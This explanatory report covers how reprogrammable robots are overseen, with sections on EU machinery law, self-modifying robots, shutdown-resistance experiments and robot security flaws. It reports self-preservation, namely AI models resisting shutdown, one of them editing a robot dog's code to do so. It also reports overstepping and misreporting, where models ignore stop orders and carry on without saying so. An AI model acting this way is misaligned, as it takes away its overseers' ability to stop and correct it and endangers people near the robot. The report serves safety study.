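# Overseeing robots that can be reprogrammed: detecting changed rules and stopping the machine

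## What a robot's rules are and what counts as changing them

A robot is a programmed machine that moves itself or handles objects with some independence from a human operator. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) quotes the definition in the vocabulary standard ISO 8373, a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". A robot's behavior therefore depends on stored instructions, which people can change long after the machine has left the factory.

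When a manufacturer declares a machine safe, sometimes after an outside inspector has also examined it, the approval covers the machine's form on that day. A press or a conveyor belt keeps that form for years, and changing it usually takes physical work with tools. A modern robot receives software over a network, takes settings from its owner, and may run a large AI model that keeps notes or continues to learn. Its overseers (the operator, the manufacturer, independent inspectors and public authorities) therefore have to check whether it still matches its approved form. They also have to do this in more places than before. Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, writes in *We know how to build smarter robots* that people can now buy a humanoid robot for $14,000, with no reviewed safety certification or standard test protocol behind it.

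### Where the rules sit

A rule is any stored limit or instruction that constrains what a robot may do. Robots store their rules in several layers, and different people can change the rules in each layer.

| Layer | What it is | Who can normally write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | A switch or relay that physically cuts power, for instance when a cover opens | Anyone with tools and access to the machine |
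| Safety controller | A small separate computer that enforces limits such as a maximum speed near people | The manufacturer, or a specialist installer with the manufacturer's tools |
| Motion software | The programs that plan paths and drive the joints | The manufacturer, through updates |
| Learned weights | The numbers inside a neural network, which training sets and no programmer writes by hand | The manufacturer, by retraining; the robot itself, if learning continues after delivery |
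| Settings | Adjustable values: speeds, distances, forbidden areas | The owner, the operator, a remote fleet manager |
| Prompt and memory | Written instructions to the robot's AI model, and notes it keeps from earlier work | Manufacturer and owner write the prompt; the robot writes the memory, under the influence of whoever talks to it |

Engineers have traditionally kept learning out of the layers that perform safety functions, those whose failure raises the risk of injury. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) cites the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard on functional safety, which does not recommend AI for fault correction because such software reconfigures itself as it runs. A short, fixed program is easier to check than a trained network, but it cannot recognise a person in a camera image, which robots that share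 space with people increasingly need to do.

Changes to a robot's rules can also come from a growing number of sources, including the robot itself and other robots. Kolhar sorts robots into five levels by how they produce their behaviour. At the first level, a human steers the robot directly. At the second, the robot imitates recorded demonstrations. At the third, it pauses when uncertain, asks for a correction and applies the correction to its later behaviour. At the fourth, Kolhar describes it as continuously rewriting its own policy, the learned mapping from what it senses to what it does. At the fifth, it finds its own solutions by trial and error. Fleets can also share what they learn, so a change that began in one robot can spread to another that never had the experience that caused it.

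### One rule and four ways to change it

A hypothetical humanoid robot carries boxes in a warehouse. It walks at up to 1.5 metres per second and must slow to 0.3 when a person is within two metres. Several layers together produce this behaviour. A neural network detects people in the camera images and estimates their distance. The safety controller compares that distance with the two-metre threshold, which is stored in a settings file, and caps the speed. The AI model's prompt also includes the instruction "slow down near people", which influences how the model plans routes, but the safety controller does not use it.

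The manufacturer might cut the distance to 1.5 metres in an update because new cameras react faster. The warehouse owner might lower it to half a metre because the robot keeps slowing down for staff. An intruder in the fleet's management system might set it to zero. Or the robot might keep training its person detector during work, on data that label every slowdown as lost time, until the detector no longer reports someone crouching behind a pallet, even though the distance in the settings file is still two metres.

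All four are reprogramming, which means any change to a robot's rules after approval or delivery, whoever makes it. The robot's own change is also self-modification, which is reprogramming that the robot carries out itself, through learning or by rewriting its code, settings or memory. Neither term implies that anything has gone wrong. The manufacturer's update is an authorised change, since someone entitled to make it did so through the approved process, and it may well make the robot safer. The intruder's edit is tampering. The owner's change could be either. If the manual lets owners choose any distance above one metre, setting it to 1.2 metres is authorised, but getting round the limit to set it to 0.5 metres is tampering, even though the robot is the owner's property.

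Many changes in a working robot's behaviour happen without reprogramming. In ordinary adaptation, the same rules produce different movements in new circumstances. The warehouse humanoid, for example, takes shorter steps on a wet floor and picks another route when a forklift blocks the aisle. A malfunction leaves the rules intact but prevents the robot from carrying them out, as when a camera fails and the controller receives no distance to compare. Wear has the same effect gradually. With worn brakes, the robot still starts to slow at two metres but reaches its low speed half a metre too late.

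Stored rules and visible behaviour can thus come apart, which gives four combinations.

| | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored rules unchanged** | The robot slows at two metres, as on the day of approval | Dust on a camera lens hides people, and the robot passes them at full speed |
| **Stored rules changed** | Someone has switched the rule off for the night shift, but nobody has yet worked a night shift | The owner has set half a metre, and the robot walks fast until it is almost touching people |

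The mixed cases are the difficult ones. An inspector who compares the robot's files with the approved ones would catch the night-shift edit but miss the dusty lens. A supervisor who watches the robot work would eventually notice the effect of the lens, but could watch for months without learning of the edit. An overseer who relies on only one of these methods will miss some changes, and an intruder has every reason to make changes of that kind.

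Engineers compare files using hashes, digital signatures and logs. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing one character produces an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same one. A digital signature ties a file to its source. The manufacturer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A log is a time-ordered record of events, such as who loaded which version and when. It is of little use if the person who made a change can also edit the log.

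These tools check files without interpreting their contents. If the settings file has the right hash, the figure in it is still two metres. If the person detector's hash has changed, the overseer knows that some of its millions of numbers differ, but not whether the robot slows for a crouching worker. A signature doesn't make a file safe, because a manufacturer can sign a file that contains a mistake.

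### When the law sees a new machine

The main European law here is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It never uses the word "robot", but Mahler argues that anything meeting the ISO definition will regularly count as machinery, unless an exclusion applies, as it does for certain household appliances and for machines that manufacturers design specially for military use. The Regulation also contains duties to prevent and record changes. Its central concept for a machine that someone has altered, though, is "substantial modification", and Article 3(16) builds it from five conditions:

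1. The change is a modification by physical or digital means, so an edited file qualifies as readily as a welded bracket.
2. It comes after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
3. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
4. It affects safety, by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
5. The new or greater danger requires a remedy of a particular kind. Either the machine needs extra guards or protective devices that in turn force a change to its existing safety control system, or it needs extra measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong.

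All five conditions must hold. Whoever carries out such a modification legally becomes the manufacturer (Article 18) and must assess the machine afresh and declare on their own responsibility that it conforms. A non-professional who modifies their own machine for their own use is exempt. Someone who buys a humanoid for the home and removes its speed limit therefore has none of a manufacturer's duties under the Regulation, even if other people's children are sometimes near the robot.

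The four changes to the two-metre rule get different results under this test. The manufacturer's update fails the third condition if the manufacturer planned for it. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. The owner's half-metre setting, outside the permitted range, meets the first four conditions, so the result depends on the fifth. If making the robot safe again requires a fence wired into the safety controller, the owner has substantially modified the robot. If it requires only typing "2" back into the settings file, the robot needs no new guard, and there is a decent argument that no substantial modification took place. Recital 26 is looser and mentions only "new significant protective measures", but the article is the operative text, and its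 wording fits an added physical part better than an edited number.

Article 18 fits the remaining two changes poorly. Read literally, it could give an intruder the duties of a manufacturer, including filing paperwork, which would help nobody. It also applies to a "natural or legal person", which a robot is not. If the warehouse humanoid's own training stops its detector from working, the change might meet the definition in Article 3(16) but leave nobody to bear the duties in Article 18. If the manufacturer intended the robot to learn at work, the change may not meet the definition at all, because the Regulation treats the foreseeable results of intended learning as part of the first risk assessment. The definition therefore gives an overseer little help with self-modification. The Regulation deals with learning machines mainly through a different phrase.

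### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

That phrase is "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It appears in the Regulation's list of high-risk products and in several of its safety requirements, but none of the 38 definitions in Article 3 explains it. Broadly, it refers to machine behaviour that develops through machine learning. People disagree about when that development has to happen. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after delivery. A broad reading also covers a network that the manufacturer trained and froze before installing it, which describes most of the machine learning now in use.

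The choice between the narrow and broad readings can affect who assesses a safety component. Suppose the warehouse robot's person detector is a camera unit that its maker sells separately, with a frozen network inside. Devices that detect people are in Part B of the Regulation's Annex I, and their makers may assess them in-house if they follow harmonised standards (officially recognised technical standards) that cover every relevant requirement. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour are in Part A, where a notified body, an inspection organisation designated by a member state, must take part. The maker may therefore be able to certify its own detector under the narrow reading, but needs a notified body under the broad one.

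The certification company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading. It says the test under the Regulation is what a system can do, not when it learned to do it, because a frozen network still reacts to situations that nobody programmed it for. Recital 54 gives this some support. It justifies outside assessment by the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of such systems, and a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that is still learning. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, a shorter Intertek notice, is less firm and says only that fixed models "may" count. Intertek also sells assessments of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading.

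Much of the Regulation's own wording supports the opposite reading. Recital 55 exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can no longer do either. The annex on safety requirements refers to an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the product's life. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, also connects the phrase with how a machine behaves once it is on the market. But recital 55 also requires that exempt software be programmed only to execute certain automated functions. It is doubtful whether anyone "programs" a neural network in that sense, so the exemption may not cover a frozen detector.

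Mahler reads the phrase as self-learning and observes that the Regulation does not define how the behaviour evolves. The phrase remains ambiguous on this reading, because "self-learning" has the same two meanings. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) criticises writers for confusing self-learning, in which a system finds patterns in its training data without supervision, with continuous learning. A system can do the first in a laboratory and not change afterwards.

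Official guidance has not settled the matter. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, record that guidance on AI was still pending and that the Commission confirmed its planned guide to the Regulation would be supportive and non-binding. The expert group endorsed four chapters of the guide on 5 November. The draft on AI-based safety functions was not among them, and IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editors of the Commission's guide had yet to agree on it. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) state that where a machine contains an embedded "self-evolving system", which they do not define, the inspector assesses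 only that system.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, also leaves the phrase undefined. Its amendments to the Machinery Regulation, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, change Articles 8, 20 and 47 but not the definitions. The law moves the technical requirements for AI safety functions in machines out of the EU's AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of what is affected. The Commission must write the new requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The missing definition may then matter more, because the new requirements will cover AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk. As Mahler explains, a robot's safety component enters that class only if the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment, which for learned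 components can depend on the undefined phrase.

The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, since "evolving" describes something still under way. A cautious manufacturer may still go to a notified body, because a manufacturer that wrongly relies on the narrow reading will have sold robots without a certificate they needed. The dispute matters less for detecting changed rules than for certification. Training before delivery is not reprogramming on either reading, because the approved robot already contains the results of that training.

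### Hard cases

When a technician recalibrates the warehouse robot's depth camera after a knock, the two-metre setting stays the same, but the correction factor that converts camera signals into metres changes, and so does the point where the robot begins to slow. It makes sense to treat a value that a safety function relies on as part of the rule. Recalibration then counts as reprogramming, and although it is almost always authorised, it belongs in the log. Leaving it out would make tampering easy, because a false correction factor can make the robot start slowing at one metre instead of two without anyone changing the setting. Recital 26 keeps repair and maintenance out of "substantial modification" as long as the machine still meets the safety requirements, so it exempts an honest recalibration but not a false one.

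Suppose a shift leader tells the robot that people in orange vests have had safety training and that it need not slow down for them. The robot saves this as a note and consults it every day. This is reprogramming, because the note is a stored instruction that loosens a constraint. It is also self-modification, because the robot wrote the note, even though the idea came from a human. An investigator would want to know both facts. The weights, motion software and settings file still match their approved hashes. How much harm follows depends on which layer enforces the two-metre rule. If the safety controller enforces it independently, the note changes how the robot plans its route but not how fast it passes people. If the rule exists only as a sentence in the robot's prompt, the note can cancel it.

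If an owner replaces a robot's hands with grippers that reach forty centimetres further, a person two metres from the robot's body is closer to its moving parts, but nobody has reprogrammed the robot because no stored rule has changed. The swap can still be a substantial modification in law if the manufacturer did not foresee the grippers and their weight calls for new measures to keep the robot from toppling. The Regulation has a separate category, "interchangeable equipment", for attachments that an operator fits to give a machine a new function, but it expressly excludes tools, and it is arguable whether a gripper is one. Mahler points out that a new arm or hand may also require someone to widen the limits on the robot's tasks and movement space. If the owner edits those limits to suit the grippers, the swap does involve reprogramming.

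In the last case, a worker in a hurry persuades the robot to break its rule once, with a story about an emergency, and the robot walks past a colleague at full speed. The stored rules stay the same, so an inspection of the software that evening would find nothing. By the definition, this is changed behaviour under unchanged rules, as with the dusty lens, rather than reprogramming. The boundary is not entirely firm, however, because an AI model holds the current conversation in a temporary working text and acts on that text while it remains. If the robot clears the text after each task, the worker's story affects its behaviour for only a minute or two. If the robot runs for three weeks without a restart, the story may affect its behaviour for all three weeks, and the story then differs from the note about orange vests only in where the robot keeps it.

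## Robots that alter their own instructions

A robot can change its own stored rules in three ways. Its learned weights can shift as it works, an AI agent can rewrite its code or settings, and its AI model can edit the notes and prompts it reads later. All three were in use on physical robots in 2026. The documented cases are research projects and fleets supervised by their developers, so they show that robots can change their own rules but are weaker evidence of what robots in shops and homes usually do.

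### Weights, code and notes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, updated the neural network controlling 16 two-armed robots while the robots worked. They started from a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The robots attempted eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and sent records of their attempts to a central learner. The learner combined these records with older data, adjusted the network's weights and periodically sent the new version to the whole fleet. The average success rate eventually reached 95%, and training typically needed only a few hours of real-world practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the same idea to 96 robots, with human operators marking whether each attempt succeeded.

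This procedure could weaken a robot's safety rules even though it isn't aimed at them. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 when a task ends in success and 0 otherwise, and their formula can discount later successes. The update is meant to make each action's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(Q/λ), where Q is the reward the learner predicts after the action and λ sets how closely the robot keeps to its old behaviour. Suppose the warehouse humanoid passes a crouching worker slowly nine times in ten, and the learner predicts 0.2 more reward for passing fast. With λ at 0.1, the fast pass's weight relative to the slow pass is multiplied by e², about 7.4, and its share rises from 10% to about 45%. If the rule to pass slowly existed only in the learned weights, the robot would now break it almost half the time, without anyone having edited a speed limit.

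A central learner lets the manufacturer test each version before release. A robot that trained itself on board would have no testing step unless its designers built one in.

When an AI agent rewrites a robot's code, people can at least read the change. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), one agent chooses what a real robot should practise, and another writes the programs, runs them on the robot and diagnoses the failures. Developers can then freeze the finished code, which the robot runs without calling a language model. In *RoboEvo²* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra receives the task, camera frames, the failure and the current skill programs, and returns a revision. The developers save the accepted code, memory and weights after every round and keep earlier revisions of each skill, so an investigator could trace when a skill changed.

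Projects differ in how much they let the agent change. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) lets the agent revise its skills and written lessons but fixes the model's weights, the task goals and the interface to the robot. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), agents rewrote robot skills over 123 rounds and could install outside models for perception and planning, but every change had to pass physical tests in simulation before the robot used it. Humans could repair the testing software but not the skills.

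Stored notes are the easiest of the three to overlook because they look like ordinary text. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) counts something as memory only if the robot writes it during operation and retrieves it for later tasks. The note about orange vests meets that definition.

*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a robot whose memory comes from OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant program. Its long-term files hold facts about the user, preferences and persistent instructions. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), an OpenClaw agent writes its own main memory file, which the program reloads at the start of each session. The model can also write the contents of its start-up files, although the developer decides which files go into the prompt. A sentence the model writes in one session can therefore constrain it, or release it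 from a constraint, in a later one. On the physical robot, the agent weighs stored text against the current scene and the safety constraints, then sends a structured request through a gateway, so the text does not drive the motors directly. A bad note can still influence what the agent requests.

### When an agent has reason to change its rules

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its own goals, since a future version that pursues the same goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and proved that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

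At each time step in their model, the agent chooses an action and also the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The utility function gives every history of events a score between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected sum of these scores, with the score at each later step multiplied by a further factor of γ, which is below 1. The three kinds of agent differ in how they calculate that sum.

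| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future; the result is the same | Its best plan is to give itself a function that always returns 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one, as if it could not change | It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident |
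| Realistic | The present one | The one it will really have | Any change it makes leaves it acting optimally by its original function |

If the warehouse humanoid were a hedonistic agent scored on boxes moved, its best option would be to give itself full marks forever. The sum would then be 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value (10 if γ is 0.9), even if it never moved another box. A realistic agent would judge this change by its present function, which counts boxes, and reject it because its altered successor would move fewer. The proof applies the same reasoning at each step. An optimal agent doesn't choose a successor that would act worse in some possible circumstance, because that would lower its expected score, and the same holds for the successor's own choice. An earlier proof in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict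 gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result also holds when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

The theorem about realistic agents needs strong assumptions. The agent must start with an optimal policy and know what each modification would do. Its beliefs and scores must not depend on the modifications, and nobody else may alter the agent. The model also lets the agent make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real robot can do. This strengthens the result, because the agent declines harmful changes even when all of them are available.

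Two limits of the theorem matter more for robots. First, the framework does not count standard learning algorithms as self-modification, because the agent follows one fixed learning policy even while its responses change. The theorem therefore does not protect against the drift in the crouching-worker example. Second, it protects only what the utility function includes. If the function counts boxes and ignores distance from people, the agent has no reason to preserve the two-metre rule and may have a reason to remove it.

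Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified utility function. The property that protects a robot's goals from an intruder therefore also protects them from the manufacturer.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when an agent will resist being shut down. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably act to prevent its stop button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Designers could try to build agents that do care about interfering. Thorstad also objects to the simpler argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. An agent may have several goals, including respect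 for human preferences, and staying on may serve one of them without serving the whole set. Whether real models resist being stopped therefore depends on what they learned in training, which only experiments can show.

### Self-improving agents

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial according to its current utility function. Working systems use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a software agent that writes code, including its own. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that the system tests each candidate version, and that improved versions then modify themselves.

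A similar loop for robot control produced modest results. In *JustRUA* (2026), a coding agent wrote a library of extra operations, such as grasping and pushing, for a GPT-6 model that controls a robot. After each of five rounds, the agent reviewed scores, action logs and videos and revised the operations. The model made fewer empty grasps. On tasks the agent had already reviewed, the model scored slightly higher with the final library than it had during the loop, but on the evaluation set it only matched its score without the library.

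Luo and colleagues find that existing robot studies show better behaviour and better learning procedures, but have yet to isolate gains from a robot improving its own ability to improve. They also explain that tests give less protection on a robot than in software. The robot judges success through sensors, which can miss things, and learning can then reinforce a misjudged action and carry it out on real hardware. If that action damages an object, restoring the old software doesn't repair it.

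### A robot dog with a shutdown button

On 12 February 2026 Palisade Research, an institute that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, which describes a test on a physical robot. A language model controlled a robot dog to patrol a room. It received images from the dog's camera and issued movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

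When the camera showed a human pressing the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Its interference included changing the robot's own code. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made interference rarer but did not eliminate it in the simulated trials. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the physical and simulated results are compatible. Neither is strong evidence of how a different robot with a different task would behave.

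### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

The larger body of evidence comes from software. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through simple maths problems and was told partway through that requesting another problem would shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to.

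Models differed widely in how often they resisted shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about shutdown. An instruction to comply in the user's message cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. This is a problem for robots, because a manufacturer would naturally put a lasting safety rule there.

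Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. Its interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as failure, a stricter measure than Palisade's. Without advance warning, the model complied at once in 7% of 1,000 runs. Warning it that it should allow shutdown raised this to 84%. When the instructions also explained how to comply and made clear that shutdown outranked the maths task, compliance reached 100%, and it stayed there when the team told the model that a newer one would replace it. The clarified instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied fully when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task.

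Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to finish a task under conflicting orders, and that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. The team does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation or claim that its wording would work everywhere. It also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, later repeated part of the work on o4-mini. The model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with DeepMind's.

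Commenters on the DeepMind post disputed the interpretation of the experiment. One argued that a model that works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing is already reasoning in the way theorists fear, and that a clear instruction only outweighs this reasoning in one case. Someone replied that the experiment shows only a model staying on to finish a given task, not a general tendency to preserve itself. Staying on to finish a task is still dangerous for someone standing beside a moving robot, since every working robot has a task. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because better wording can fix an ambiguous order, but a model that reasons its way around many kinds of interruption would need a new patch for each.

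### Stop requests in the middle of other work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models on recorded sessions of software work instead of a single maths puzzle. It inserted a stop request at various points in the sessions and recorded how the models responded. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first use a digital signature to check whether the request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any one model on one set was 11.7%.

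The signature check made a large difference. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Its last column covers stop requests that the researchers planted in files and query results. A model should ignore these requests.

| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
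| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of the disobedience by models that didn't check the signature seems to be reasonable suspicion. Fable 5 ignored many unsigned requests but also nearly all the planted ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both kinds. But suspicion doesn't explain all the disobedience, because in the recorded sessions of real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. Some models said they continued because their work was unfinished. When a stop request mentioned that the budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry.

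Biyani and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to prevent a stop request from being sent, or whether it would resist for the sake of goals it had acquired in training. All the tasks were in software engineering, and none involved robots. They recorded only the model's reply, so an answer of "stop" does not prove that a running machine would have halted.

### Robots in ordinary use

A robot with frozen weights, fixed code and no lasting memory cannot alter its rules by any of the three routes. The robot dog's 52% is a poor forecast for a robot that runs a large AI model, because the model in that trial could reach the code that carried out the shutdown. A stop that the robot's software cannot alter prevents the model from interfering in this way, regardless of why it would interfere. The trial shows that a red button gives no assurance by itself, because people in the room cannot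 tell by looking whether it cuts the power or sends a message to software that the model can edit.

Clear instructions help, but a workplace will not always provide them. For example, a manager may tell the warehouse humanoid to finish loading a truck by six, and then at ten to six a worker tells it to stop. Conflicts like this produced resistance in the software tests, and the robot may give no sign that it is refusing. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, the model carried on without registering a refusal or delay in 77% of the non-compliant responses. DeepMind recorded no failures in 1,000 runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots, each stopped once a day, would have about three failures a day.

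A robot's learning and note-taking may well matter more in daily use than resistance to shutdown, because they can loosen a rule without causing any conflict with the people around it. The EU's Machinery Regulation will forbid machine-generated rule changes that could create a hazard, but nobody appears to have measured how often working robots make such changes. A robot that saves the shift leader's remark about orange vests is using its memory as its designers intended, so an overseer who looked only for failed tests or refused commands would find nothing wrong.

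## Users and intruders who alter a robot

Most people who might change the warehouse humanoid's rules have an ordinary reason. The owner may want fewer slowdowns, or may be replacing a broken camera or installing better software than the manufacturer offers. A worker in a hurry may persuade the robot's AI model to ignore a rule. An intruder, however, may want to spy, steal the robot or hurt someone.

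An owner who removes a limit has the same passwords, tools and physical access as one who repairs a camera, and a settings file doesn't record the owner's purpose. A worker usually cannot open any files and can only give the robot spoken or written instructions. An intruder has no right to access the robot and depends on flaws in its software or in the manufacturer's online services.

### Robots that strangers could take over

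Many of the documented flaws are in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one that gave an attacker within Bluetooth range full control. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. The researchers told IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), that one infected robot could take over others nearby without human help. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure record from a hackers' group, dates the researchers' first contact with Unitree to May. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years.

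Unitree responded faster to the next major finding. On 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme showed that someone nearby could take full control of the G1 EDU humanoid. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates the flaw as high in severity and lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as affected (*CVE-2026-76640*, 2026). In an account quoted in Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), Laflamme warns that an intruder could replace the AI models and disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds. He tested the attack's spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room.

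Unitree had already changed its cloud service in July. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker going through that service now needs either an account bound to the particular robot or a key obtained beforehand. The change shut out most strangers but not owners, who have such an account.

Home robots have similar weaknesses. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 bought two Shark robot vacuums and found that he could use one to command the other. On some models this gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he watched one cloud region for a day and saw the serial numbers of about 674,000 vacuums whose replies suggested they had the same command feature. These vacuums might have been exposed, but the figure doesn't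 measure attacks. He told the manufacturer on 1 March, and the flaw was still open when Tom's Hardware covered his findings in July. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes flaws that could let an attacker send malicious updates to another brand of vacuum.

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws in its control app. Someone on the robot's internal network could steer it, watch through its cameras or trigger its emergency stop. An attacker could also disconnect the real operator and prevent them from regaining control. Nine months earlier, INCIBE's advisory of the same title (2025) listed three other flaws in the robot, one of them critical.

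By 4 December 2026, manufacturers had fixed some of these flaws but not all.

| Robot | State of the fix |
|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 (2025 finding) | Unitree said in September 2025 that it had completed most fixes and would release them soon |
| Unitree G1 EDU (2026 finding) | Unitree fixed its cloud service in July; firmware 1.5.5.0, from September, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it |
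| Shark vacuums | SharkNinja fixed the flaw in its cloud service in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install |
| Ecovacs vacuums | CISA lists only software older than certain versions as affected |
| Vision 60 (July 2026 finding) | INCIBE reports no fix |

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), a copy of an official record from 24 October, rates another flaw in the Go2 at 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The entry lists no fixed version, although an AI-generated note beside it recommends upgrading to 1.1.11.5. The entry reports no known attacks, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. The findings show what intruders could do but give little evidence of how often anyone does it.

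On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., 897 of the 1,134 records that the group assessed describe attacks over a network or from nearby, and only 8 describe attacks that require touching the hardware. The group judged that 81 of the 255 records specific to robots describe flaws that could seriously endanger people. Only 127 of the 255, about half, have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software.

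The database counts disclosed flaws, not robots in use, and some manufacturers may have fixed flaws without saying so. Its contents also depend on which robots researchers choose to test. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Unitree's long list of flaws is therefore weak evidence that its robots are worse than others. Factory robots have had flaws too. IOActive (2026), a security company, says its 2017 study found nearly 50 flaws across more than a dozen robots, and that its researchers successfully attacked industrial models designed to work beside people.

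### Talking a robot out of its rules

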